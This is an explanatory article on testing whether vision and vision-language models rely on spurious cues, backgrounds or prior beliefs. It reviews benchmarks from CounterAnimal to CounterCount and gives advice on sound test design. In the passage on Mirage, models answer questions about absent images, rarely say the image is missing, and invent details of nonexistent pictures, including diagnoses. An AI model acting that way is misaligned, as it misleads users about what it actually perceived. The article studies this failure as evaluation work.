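Sketches remove most of an object's texture and keep its shape, and some researchers have tested shape recognition separately. In September 2026, a team led by Biyu He of New York University published a study in *iScience* comparing people to more than 200 neural networks. The team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, as dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* reports. Some became solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur without an outline, or many small copies of an object filling the picture, which kept its details but not its overall shape.

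No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. In a further experiment with outlines of animals and objects filled with small crosses, people still named the shapes easily, but most of the networks classified cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail.

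Some of the networks were trained on images and text together, as CLIP is. According to dpa-AFX, these came closer to human accuracy overall than conventional image classifiers, but they lost that advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or had to be judged alone. The news report doesn't identify the models or their training data, so the result can't be tied to particular web corpora. It fits the experiments with renditions, however. The web has very few images like a cat made of crosses, but it has plenty of cartoons and clip art, from which a model can learn to recognize objects without realistic texture.

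Other comparisons agree only in part. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-like Vision* tested 50 people and more than 1,000 models on objects shown as broken outlines. People recognised the objects accurately even when few pieces of the outline remained, and most models benefited much less than people did from additional pieces. However, the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that commercial AI tools easily recognised an outline of a banana and a silhouette of a bear. Those two pictures are much easier than a systematic test, and simple outlines of bananas are common on the web.

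Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) covered up parts of natural photographs. On the most heavily covered ones, vision-language models were more accurate than people, while most models trained on images alone became much less accurate. People may have been at a disadvantage because they had to categorise the pictures rapidly. The visible parts of a covered photograph keep their natural texture, which a silhouette lacks, so a model that relies on texture could do well on covered photographs and badly on silhouettes.

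A network that labels a cat made of crosses "chain mail" has recognised a texture that is in the picture but given it more weight than the cat's outline. A test on unfamiliar images can't distinguish this error from never having learned the outline. Telling them apart requires changing texture and shape independently, as He's team did, and checking which one determines the network's answer.

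## Testing whether a model relies on a spurious cue

Testing whether a model relies on a suspected cue requires images in which the cue suggests the wrong answer, such as cows on sand. Ordinary test sets contain few such images, so testers have to score them separately or build a test around them.

### Worst-group accuracy

The usual method divides the test images into groups, one for each combination of class and cue, and reports the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

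$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i=y_i]$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$, and the term in the sum is 1 if the model's answer $\hat{y}_i$ matches the correct answer $y_i$ and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a test has 1,000 photographs of cows and camels. In 900 of them the background is the usual one for the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels), and the model gets 96% right. In the other 100 the backgrounds are swapped, and it gets 40% right. Its average accuracy is 90.4% (864 + 40 correct out of 1,000), but if it does equally well on both animals, its worst-group accuracy is only 40%. A second model ignores the background and gets 90% right in every group, so its average and worst-group accuracy are both 90%. Anyone who compared only the averages would choose the first model.

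*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) reports CLIP's worst-group accuracy, its average accuracy and the gap between them on Waterbirds, the dataset of pasted birds described earlier. The gap is marked even though CLIP was not trained on Waterbirds, so CLIP must have learned elsewhere to associate birds with backgrounds. The paper leaves out CelebA, portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, because it finds no significant bias in zero-shot CLIP on them. A correlation that misleads classifiers trained on a particular dataset does not necessarily mislead a model trained on web data.

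Worst-group accuracy is less reliable when the groups are small or numerous. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 20 groups of 25 images, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be around 65%. Choosing the worst result after seeing all of them makes the model look worse than it is. This effect is larger in tests whose makers choose images by looking at a model's errors.

For a yes-or-no question such as "Is there a boat in the image?", the four groups are defined by whether the object is present and whether the cue is present. The most informative group has the cue without the object, such as a harbour with no boats, because a model that relies on the cue will incorrectly answer "yes". *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this division to prepare data for models as recent as Qwen3.5-9B. A language model proposes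 likely cues for each object, and a detector scores every image for those cues.

### Sorting natural photographs by background

Most older robustness tests contain images that ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin et al., 2024) argued that such tests can miss the cues that CLIP learned from its own training data. To look for those cues, Wang, Lin and colleagues built the CounterAnimal dataset in four steps.

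1. Collect photographs. The team took animal names from ImageNet and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife.
2. Remove bad ones. They discarded photographs with the wrong animal, more than one kind of animal, damaged pixels, or an animal that was small or mostly hidden.
3. Label the backgrounds. They sorted the rest by hand into 14 types of background, such as snow, grass, water and sky.
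4. Find the backgrounds that matter. They ran a CLIP model (ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-400M) on the photographs, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers. They kept an animal if accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became its "easy" group and the one with the lowest its "hard" group.

The resulting dataset covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees. Averaged over the 45 animals, its accuracy was 67.1% on the easy groups and 37.0% on the hard ones.

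Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard groups, including those trained on OpenAI's data. Two generative models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, dropped less, by 10 and 8 points, on a version of the test with 20 possible answers. The smaller drops are weak evidence that these models rely less on backgrounds, because LLaVA-1.5 recognised only 40% of the easy photographs, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

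Ordinary ImageNet classifiers had smaller drops than CLIP models with the same type of encoder, which was surprising because CLIP had looked far more robust in earlier tests. But the groups were chosen using one CLIP model's errors, so some of the backgrounds counted as hard may be hard for CLIP models in particular, or only for that one model.

### Letting the other side choose

Wang and colleagues tested this in an appendix by repeating the procedure with an ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50, to choose the groups. They called the result CounterAnimal-I. The table gives the drop in accuracy from the easy group to the hard group, in percentage points.

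| Model | Groups chosen by CLIP | Groups chosen by ImageNet ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (chose the first set) | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, OpenAI | 23.3 | 18.3 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/32 | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 (chose the second set) | 15.4 | 27.7 |

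When the ImageNet classifier is used to choose the groups, the comparison reverses, and every ImageNet model in the table has a larger drop than its OpenAI CLIP counterpart. In each set, the model used to choose the groups has the largest drop of all models tested, including those not shown here.

The team replies that the procedure should behave this way. LAION and ImageNet contain different spurious correlations, so a test for the cues a model relies on has to start from the errors of that kind of model. This is a good defence of using CounterAnimal to find CLIP's weak spots, but it doesn't support the broader claim that ImageNet models are more robust. Averaged over the two columns, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 drops by 21.7 points and the ImageNet version by 19.2. The average is rough because the two sets contain different photographs, but the remaining difference is small. The ImageNet classifiers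 also have an advantage unrelated to backgrounds, since they were trained on labelled examples of exactly these classes.

Part of the measured drop depends on the prompt and on the model used to choose the groups. For that model, the drop fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points when the team averaged over OpenAI's 80 phrasings instead of using "A photo of a ...". The results for some animals also differ in other models. A ViT-B/16 trained on the same data recognised beavers more often on the supposedly hard background (85.0%) than on the easy one (75.7%). The team acknowledges that its procedure may have overfitted to the model used to choose the groups in such cases.

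To connect the drops to the training data, Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B for each animal's name and counted the backgrounds in the 100 closest matches. Polar bears appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once. In their published counts, the easy background was more common than the hard one for 36 of 44 animals. This is consistent with CLIP having learned the pairings from the web, but many of the counts are very small (one flamingo in water, none against the sky). The search also ranks images by how well they match the name, which may favour typical backgrounds and skew the counts.

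### Whether the background explains the gap

CounterAnimal compares photographs of different individual animals. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, so its pose changes with the background. A vulture in a tree may be partly hidden by branches, even after the team removed the worst cases. Either difference could lower accuracy for a model that does not use the background.

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) presents a method meant to separate these causes. It groups the patches of an image into regions that CLIP represents similarly, then hides one region at a time from the encoder. The more the match between image and class name weakens, the more that region contributed. A second program outlines the animal, so researchers can see whether the evidence for a wrong answer came mostly from the animal or from its surroundings.

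A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The method attributed 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones to the background. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. If these figures are right, the background caused errors on about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones. This difference of 1.4 percentage points would account for less than a tenth of the 14.5-point gap between the two error rates.

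That is probably an underestimate. Suppose a model scores a spotted cat as equally similar to "jaguar" and "cheetah", and the grass behind it raises the score for "cheetah" just enough to make that the prediction. Nearly all the evidence for "cheetah" comes from the animal, so the method would attribute the error to the animal, although a different background would have prevented it.

Removing the background tests this more directly. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut objects out of images before classifying them. On Waterbirds, this brought accuracy close to 100% as long as the program picked out the right object, as expected if the background caused the errors. On CounterAnimal, two strong CLIP models had gaps of about 10 and 6 points, which remained after the background was removed. For those two models, something else about the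 hard photographs must cause most of the gap. Weaker models, with gaps two or three times as large, may depend on the background more.

Backgrounds can still matter a lot in other tests. Agarwal and colleagues took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used the image editor Emu2 to place every object on 20 different backgrounds, from beaches to kitchens. On these 33,000 images, the same CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. But the test compares edited images with unedited photographs, so any damage the editor did to the objects also lowers the score. Using the same editor to place each object on a typical background as well would show how much of the drop comes from the editing alone.

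### Starting from errors

CounterAnimal and the edited images test only background cues. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead drew cues from a generative model's mistakes. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing tests, then narrowed down the 11,225 it got wrong.

- GPT-4o looked at each error and named features of the image that might have caused it. It accepted 1,717 errors as the result of a spurious cue.
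- People reviewed those and agreed in 194 cases, correcting the description of the cue where necessary.
- For each case, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. Stable Diffusion generated ten images from each description, and people checked them.
- The team tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max on the images. They kept a case if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of the three by 30 points or more.

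This left 124 cues. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine, and the question is about the weather. The correct answer is "sunny" in both sets of generated images, but only one set has umbrellas. Because the question and answer stay the same, it is much easier to attribute a drop in accuracy to the umbrella than to attribute a difference between two groups of wildlife photographs to the background.

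Human reviewers rejected almost nine in ten of the errors that GPT-4o had accepted. GPT-4o's instructions included the sentence "The error is most likely due to spurious correlation", which would encourage it to accept too many.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the 124 original photographs (the "anchors"), the 1,240 generated images with the cue, and 1,240 ordinary questions from the same four sources. Guessing would give 40.7% accuracy, so many questions must have fewer than four options.

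| Model | Anchors | Generated, with cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.0% | 24.6% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
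| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Every model did worse than guessing on the anchors, partly because the team chose only anchors that GPT-4o had already answered wrongly. GPT-4o would score 0% on them if it always gave the same answers, so its 15.3% measures only how often its answers changed. The other models learned from similar data and tend to make similar mistakes, so the anchors are harder than average for them too. GPT-4o rose from joint last of the 15 models on the anchors to third on the generated images.

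The 30-point rule introduces a second bias. With ten images on each side, 30 points is a difference of three images. If a model is right 70% of the time whether or not the cue is present, it would still get at least three more images right without the cue in about 11% of cases by chance. With three such models whose errors are independent, at least one would pass in about 29% of cases, so about 57 of the 194 cues would have passed even if none had any effect. Since 124 passed, many of them must be real, but some probably aren't. Chance would matter less where models are nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

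The final scores come from the same images used to decide which cues to keep, so the three models used for that selection probably score too low on images with the cue. Ranking them against the other 12 models on those images is unfair to them. The team could remove the bias by generating new images for the 124 cues and testing all 15 models on them.

The results table also compares the images with the cue to ordinary questions, which cover other subjects and use real photographs. The gaps of 30 to 50 points between these two columns combine the effect of the cue with the effects of every other difference. The matched images without the cue would be a much better comparison, but the team used them mainly to select the cases.

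Some of the 124 cues also fall outside the usual meaning of a spurious correlation. The largest category, at 37%, is "visual predominance", where a model answers about the most striking thing in the picture, such as someone jumping in the centre, when the question is about a person sitting in the corner. The model may have misread which person the question refers to without having learned any link between jumping and the answer. Objects that usually occur together make up 33% and have a more obvious connection to the training data. In one example, a model describes a person as skiing when they are walking and carrying ski poles.

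All 15 models have since been replaced by newer ones, and Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning considerably raised the scores of two of them. In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues compared 194 public contrastive models from 16 families, far more than the few dozen in CounterAnimal. *Partition-Aware Unlearning* tests the generative models Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on several sets of questions, including MM-SpuBench. In MM-SpuBench, a model is shown an object and must choose which of four features best identifies it, when only one belongs to the object and the other three are spurious. As Yang and colleagues point out, a model may choose a spurious feature and still have recognised the object by the right one. A model's stated reasons are weaker evidence of reliance on a cue than a change in its answer when the cue is removed.

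### Searching for cues automatically

All these tests need a person to suspect a cue or to recognise one in an error. *RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for cues in contrastive models fine-tuned on a smaller dataset. It needs test images with correct class labels, but no labels for cues.

RaVL cuts every image into regions, encodes each region with the model under test, and groups similar regions into clusters. One cluster might contain flowers and another wings. It then looks at images that the model got wrong and checks which region most resembles the wrong class. If the model calls a bird a "butterfly" and the region most similar to "butterfly" is a flower, that counts against the flower cluster. RaVL discards clusters that are seldom to blame and ranks the others by how much accuracy changes when they are present:

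$$G_c=\sum_y w_y\,\big|p_y^{\text{with}}-p_y^{\text{without}}\big|,\qquad w_y=\frac{2\min(n_y^{\text{with}},\,n_y^{\text{without}})}{n_y^{\text{with}}+n_y^{\text{without}}}$$

Here $p_y^{\text{with}}$ is the accuracy on images of class $y$ that contain a region from cluster $c$, and $n_y^{\text{with}}$ is the number of such images. The weight $w_y$ is 1 when half the images contain the feature and falls towards 0 when almost all or almost none do.

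Suppose the model recognises 95% of 100 butterflies with flowers and 70% of 100 without. The weight is 1, so butterflies add 0.25 to the flower cluster's score. If the model also recognises 60% of 50 birds with flowers and 90% of 150 without, the weight is 0.5 and birds add 0.15, for a total of 0.40. Flowers raise accuracy on butterflies and lower it on birds, as one would expect if the model uses them as a cue for butterflies.

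The RaVL paper tests whether its method finds the right cues by fine-tuning models on data with planted ones. For example, a red rectangle usually accompanied one handwritten digit, or one everyday object usually accompanied another. The test keeps only the 654 cases in which the model learned to rely on the planted cue. On average, 61.8% of RaVL's ten top-ranked results showed the cue, compared with 21.2% for a random order. None of the four earlier methods beat the random order on this full set. When the cue changed accuracy by at least 40 points, RaVL reached 91.1% and the best earlier method 42.0%. Everyday photographs were harder than digits and clothes. For one CLIP model tested on these photographs, RaVL scored 46.0% across all cues and 83.3% on the strongest.

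These planted correlations are strong and come from a small fine-tuning set, so the test doesn't show how well RaVL would find the weaker, more numerous correlations a model learns from billions of image-text pairs from the web. RaVL also can't detect a cue that never appears in the labelled images, and someone has to look at each cluster to work out what its regions share.

SPELUNKA needs no class labels and describes cues in words. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, designed it for image search, where there is often no single correct answer and therefore no accuracy to compare. It starts with a collection of images of one kind, such as faces. A captioning model describes each image, and a language model extracts the things and qualities mentioned, such as "smiling" or "white shirt". The model under test then ranks the images by how well they match a query. For each word,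 SPELUNKA compares its frequency among the top-ranked images with its frequency in the whole collection:

$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top}}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

When one model ranked a collection of face images for the query "person", people described as Asian women were 18.7 percentage points more common at the top of the ranking than in the whole collection, and smiling people were 12.3 points more common. Neither trait affects whether a face belongs to a person, so both are good candidates for spurious cues.

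The captioning model may have biases of its own. Parent and colleagues show that these need not change the direction of the result. If the captioner mentions a feature in a share $\alpha$ of the images that have it, and in a share $\beta$ of those that don't, the measured difference is

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

on average. Suppose 50% of the top images and 30% of all images show a smile, and the captioner has $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$. It will report smiles in 45% and 31%, a difference of 14 points instead of 20, but in the right direction.

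The formula assumes that the captioner makes the same kinds of mistakes at the top of the ranking as elsewhere. If the top-ranked images are clear portraits, the captioner may detect smiles more easily in them. Suppose 30% of people are smiling in both sets, but the captioner detects 90% of smiles in the top images and 70% in the whole collection. This would produce a false difference of 6 points, which is above SPELUNKA's usual 5-point threshold for reporting a feature.

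The team repeated the "person" query on a second collection of pictures to check that its findings came from the model and not from the first collection. Fourteen of the 15 associations that appeared in both collections had the same direction, though some nearly vanished. "Shirt", for example, went from 6.1 points to 0.4. So much agreement would be unlikely if the associations were noise, although similar results from Asian men and Asian women, or from several features of one model, are not independent confirmations.

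The team also trained a classifier to predict which images the model would rank in the top 5%, using only how closely each image matched 16 of the words SPELUNKA had found. The average AUC over six queries was 0.93, where guessing gives 0.5. On photographs of televisions, SPELUNKA reached 0.92 and a version of RaVL adapted for search reached 0.61. This comparison favours SPELUNKA because the task has no class labels, and RaVL was not designed to work without them. A high AUC means only that the words track the model's ranking. Some of them may describe good reasons to rank an image highly, such as "ring" in a search for jewellery.

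Parent and colleagues state that SPELUNKA finds associations but doesn't determine whether they are harmful or relevant, and that its output depends on the quality of the captions. It also can't establish what causes an association. For example, smiling faces may rank higher because they are more often well lit or turned towards the camera. Both search methods are therefore best used to list suspected cues, each of which a tester can then examine with images that differ only in that cue.

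### Building a sound test

To test the farm's monitoring system that mistakes cattle on beaches for camels, a tester could cut 100 cows out of photos and paste each onto both grass and sand with the same software. Suppose the model recognises 70 cows on both backgrounds, 20 only on grass, 4 only on sand and 6 on neither. Its accuracy is then 90% on grass and 74% on sand. The evidence that the background matters comes from the 24 cows recognised on only one background. If sand were no harder for the model than grass, about half of these would be recognised only on grass and half only on sand, and a split as uneven as 20 to 4 would occur by chance less than once in 500 tests.

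Pasting each cow onto a second patch of grass is a useful control. If many answers change there too, the model is reacting to the pasting or to small differences between images. Camels belong in the test too, because a model that relies on sand should recognise them more often on sand than on grass. If the model does not, sand may make any animal harder to see.

Accuracy scores are hard to interpret without the chance level. An accuracy of 42% is good with 1,000 possible classes, but on SpuriVerse it is hardly better than guessing. Testers should also check that a model's accuracy starts far enough above chance for a drop to show. If a model choosing between "cow" and "camel" recognises only 45% of cows on grass, it is already below the 50% expected from guessing, so a small drop on sand would not show that it ignores the background.

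Finally, the images should be chosen without using any of the models being compared. If the tester decided to test beaches because of one model's errors, that model needs a new set of cow and beach images before its score can be compared with the others. A model from the same family, or one trained on the same data, may share enough of those errors to need new images too. When no independent model is available for choosing images, the tester can use each model in turn to choose a set and then test all of them on every set, as Wang and colleagues did with CLIP and ImageNet models. This at least shows how much the choice of model affects the result.

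## Ruling out causes other than missing images and captions

Multimodal models often answer "two" when asked how many legs a parrot has in a picture that shows three. The training pairs may have contained too few parrots, or too few captions with numbers. But the model may also have relied on a learned association between parrots and two legs, or its image encoder may have failed to separate the thin legs. The encoder may even have captured all three legs without the language model using that information. More pictures of parrots would help with only some of these faults, so it is useful to identify which one applies.

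| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the image-text data | Ordinary photographs of the subject, under several names | The model fails on these too, but not on equally difficult common subjects |
| Prior belief | The familiar subject with one detail changed | Most wrong answers are the usual one |
| Weak perception | The same task with plain shapes, then with larger ones | The model fails on plain shapes and improves when they are larger |
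| Unused evidence | A simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors | The classifier succeeds where the model fails |
| Clues in the question | The same question without an image | The score hardly drops |

Several causes can act together, and most stem from training data of some kind. A model answers that parrots have two legs because nearly all the text and images it was trained on describe or show them that way. The checks test only whether the model lacked image-text pairs on the subject. Counting is a good test case because the answers are objective, although captions seldom state numbers, which also makes models more likely to miscount.

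### Familiar subjects with one detail changed

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, built VLMBias, a test made of altered pictures of familiar subjects, including 91 animals with an extra leg and an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The five models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, the models averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.7% of their answers matched the familiar version of the subject.

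| Subject | Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | One element of the design | 6.1% |
| National flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% |
| Chess and xiangqi | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions | In half the pictures, the usual answer is wrong | 50.9% |
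| Invented grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% |

The illusions are yes-or-no questions, so guessing would give 50%. Without them the average is 11.4%.

The perfect score on unaltered pictures shows that the models knew the subjects, but not that they could count. A model that recognises a Go board can answer "19" without counting the lines. No model answered correctly on the altered Go and Sudoku boards, but the models might have done badly on any grid with so many thin lines. Size seems to matter too. Accuracy was 17.6% for logos on shoes but 0.4% for logos on cars, where the logos fill much less of the picture.

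Removing the background raised average accuracy by 21 points, to 38.1%, and cut the share of familiar answers from 75.7% to 35.1%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background leads models to the familiar answer. Some of the gain may instead come from the legs or stripes filling more of the picture. Results differed little across three image resolutions, which counts against this explanation, but resolution doesn't affect how much of the picture the legs occupy. Enlarging the legs with the background still in place would be a better control.

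A smaller experiment more clearly separates the effect of prior expectations from that of perception. Before asking about an altered animal, the researchers showed the models two labelled examples, one with the normal number of legs and one with an extra leg, and hinted that the next animal had an unusual number. The share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy only rose from 0.2% to 8.3%, so prior expectations were not its only problem. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose much more, from 9.5% to 60.8%, though this may be partly guesswork, because the hint and the examples make "one more than usual" an obvious choice.

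The invented grids test whether a model can make this mistake without a memorised fact. The number of dots or tally marks in each cell follows a pattern, except in one cell. In 43.5% of cases, the models gave the number that the pattern suggested, although the grids had never appeared on the web. An expected answer therefore does not prove that a model remembered something from its training data.

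Of the later models that Vo and colleagues added, GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 30.7%. Its accuracy was 84.7% on chess pieces but only 4.8% on animals.

### Pairs that differ only in a count

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) is a more precise test. Each of its 554 pairs contains an ordinary picture and a copy in which an image editor changed the number of one part, for example by giving a rabbit four ears or a car six wheels. The team kept most of the numbers small, because models count small numbers best, and checked every pair by hand. Each question offered four answers, always including the usual count.

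Sixteen models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, based on majority votes among 25 people who had passed a trial. A single person would probably do slightly worse, but the task is clearly easy for people.

When the models answered wrongly on altered pictures, they gave the usual count 77% of the time. If they had miscounted and chosen at random among the three wrong options, the figure would have been 33%. This gap is better evidence of a prior belief than the low accuracy, which any kind of weakness could cause.

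Counting ability still plays a part. Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when there were two parts to count to 20% when there were seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary pictures showed no such decline, presumably because models can answer those from memory. Models also gave the usual count much more often when the editor had removed a part (64 to 67% of answers) than when it had added one (22 to 36%), so a test that only adds parts would underestimate the problem.

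Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, with 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on altered ones, behind the open model Gemma-4-31B with 64.6%. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off reasoning for this comparison, so the scores may understate what the models can do with it on.

### Evidence that a model has but doesn't use

The team then changed the question, the picture or the model's internal processing to see what would move the answers away from the usual count.

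| Change | Models tested | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" instead of "parrot" in the question | 16 | Almost unchanged |
| Everything blurred except the parts to count | 16 | +4.3 points |
| A warning that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 points |
| Reasoning before the answer | 4 | +3.8 points |
| More attention to the parts to count | 14 | +3.3 points |

Hiding the subject's name in the question made no difference, so the name doesn't trigger the error. Alzahrani and colleagues infer that the knowledge must come from the vision side, but this doesn't follow, because a model can recognise a parrot in the picture and then apply a fact it learned from text. Printing the subject's name above the pictures in VLMBias lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, so words can also strengthen the effect.

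Blurring leaves the legs sharp but makes the bird harder to recognise. The gain suggests that recognising the subject contributes to the error. Blurring can't prevent recognition entirely, because a leg or a feather may be enough to identify a bird. The warning helped the models by the same amount and made almost no difference to people, who were already counting.

Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input contributes to a model's next word. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, it gave the relevant parts 35% more attention than when it answered wrongly. To test whether this mattered, the researchers raised the attention score $z$ of those parts in some of the model's attention units:

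$$\tilde z = z + \ln\alpha$$

This multiplies their weight by $\alpha$, here 2 or 3, before the model rescales all weights so they add up to 1. Some settings also hid the rest of the picture from those units. The change adds no information about the picture, so if it corrects an answer, the model already had the evidence it needed.

But the 3.3-point gain is probably too high, because the team tried 12 settings for each model and used the same pictures to choose the best one and measure its gain. If each setting had no real effect and changed 55 of the 554 answers at random, each change equally likely to help or hurt, the best of 12 independent settings would still show a gain of about 2 points. The team describes the result as an upper bound. Choosing the settings on separate pictures would give a fairer estimate.

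With any one of these changes alone, average accuracy stays under 54%, more than 40 points below human accuracy. The gains can't be added together, because several of the changes may correct the same answers. CounterCount shows that models leave some evidence unused, but not that this accounts for most of their errors.

Vo and colleagues looked for unused evidence more directly in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. They trained simple classifiers on the model's vectors at successive stages to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones, and did the same for pictures of four or five plain rectangles.

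| | Mammals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the image encoder's vectors | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Classifier on the connector's output | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Classifier on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| The model's own answers | 49.7% | 65.5% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged mammals, although its last layer contained enough information to tell most of them apart. The researchers conclude that the language model's memorised knowledge overrides what the encoder detects.

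The rectangle results complicate that conclusion. Rectangles have no usual number that the model could have learned, and the last layer separates the two kinds of picture perfectly, but the model still gets only 65.5% right. It is evidently bad at turning its vectors into a count even without a learned number to bias the answer. The mammal classifiers may also have picked up traces of editing, because the five-legged pictures were made by an image editor that added a leg to a four-legged animal. Having the editor change something else in the four-legged pictures, such as an ear, would test this. The result also comes from a single model, whose language model has only 0.5 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

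### Removing the picture

A model that answers a question correctly may not have used the picture. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six standard tests without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their normal scores, and they rarely pointed out that anything was missing. On a separate set of 200 questions about absent images, the models tested described details of the nonexistent picture more than 60% of the time.

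The percentage kept is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them, which does not correct for guessing. One of the six tests consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 80% on it with images and guessed without them would keep 62.5% of its score. The paper's counts for three models on three of the tests also give lower shares, between 47% and 75%. Even so, these tests clearly contain many questions that a model can answer from the text.

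GPT-5.1 did worse when researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Test makers often use the first method to find questions that don't need an image. That method will miss some of these questions, so an auditor should try both.

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer chest X-ray questions from the text alone. They trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on a test's published questions, without the X-rays. On the test's unpublished questions, it beat every multimodal model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had learned patterns in that test that the radiologists had not, so we can infer little about its medical knowledge from the comparison. Still, a high score on such a test is not evidence that a model can read X-rays, nor is a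 low score good evidence that it needs to train on more of them.

Asadi and colleagues' remedy is to delete every question that at least one of the compared models can answer without the image. This left about a quarter of the questions in three tests. On the microscopy test, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Part of the fall comes from the filter itself, which keeps the questions where the text suggests a wrong answer. The team therefore recommends using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

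*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation for this behavior. If the text alone is often sufficient to answer training questions, ignoring the image gives a model almost as low a loss as using it. Training also never includes missing or mismatched images, so the model doesn't learn to detect them. When an image is missing, the model invents one that its training data makes likely. Because people tend to publish noteworthy images, the invented ones should be noteworthy too. This would explain why Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed diseases much more often than it reported a normal result when Asadi and colleagues asked it about nonexistent medical images.

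The explanation is a hypothesis about training. The benefit of having the image also varies greatly, from 1 to 77 points of accuracy across the ten subject areas in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. A model's success without images in one area therefore doesn't show that it ignores them in another, or that it ignores them when they are present. Testing whether it ignores an image requires a third version of the question, with an image that makes the text-based answer wrong, such as the three-legged parrot.

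### Failures that may be perceptual

Prior belief is a less likely cause of errors when a question has no usual answer and its text contains few clues. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) contains 388 such questions, based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. The tasks include finding the odd one out among similar patterns, counting the blocks in a stack, following a line through a tangle and picturing a folded shape. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model in January 2026 scored 49.7%.

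| | All | Fine differences | Following lines | Space | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | 46.2% | 43.4% | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.4% | 27.3% | 34.9% | 35.2% | 54.9% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 30.2% | 39.2% | 15.7% | 24.7% | 37.7% |
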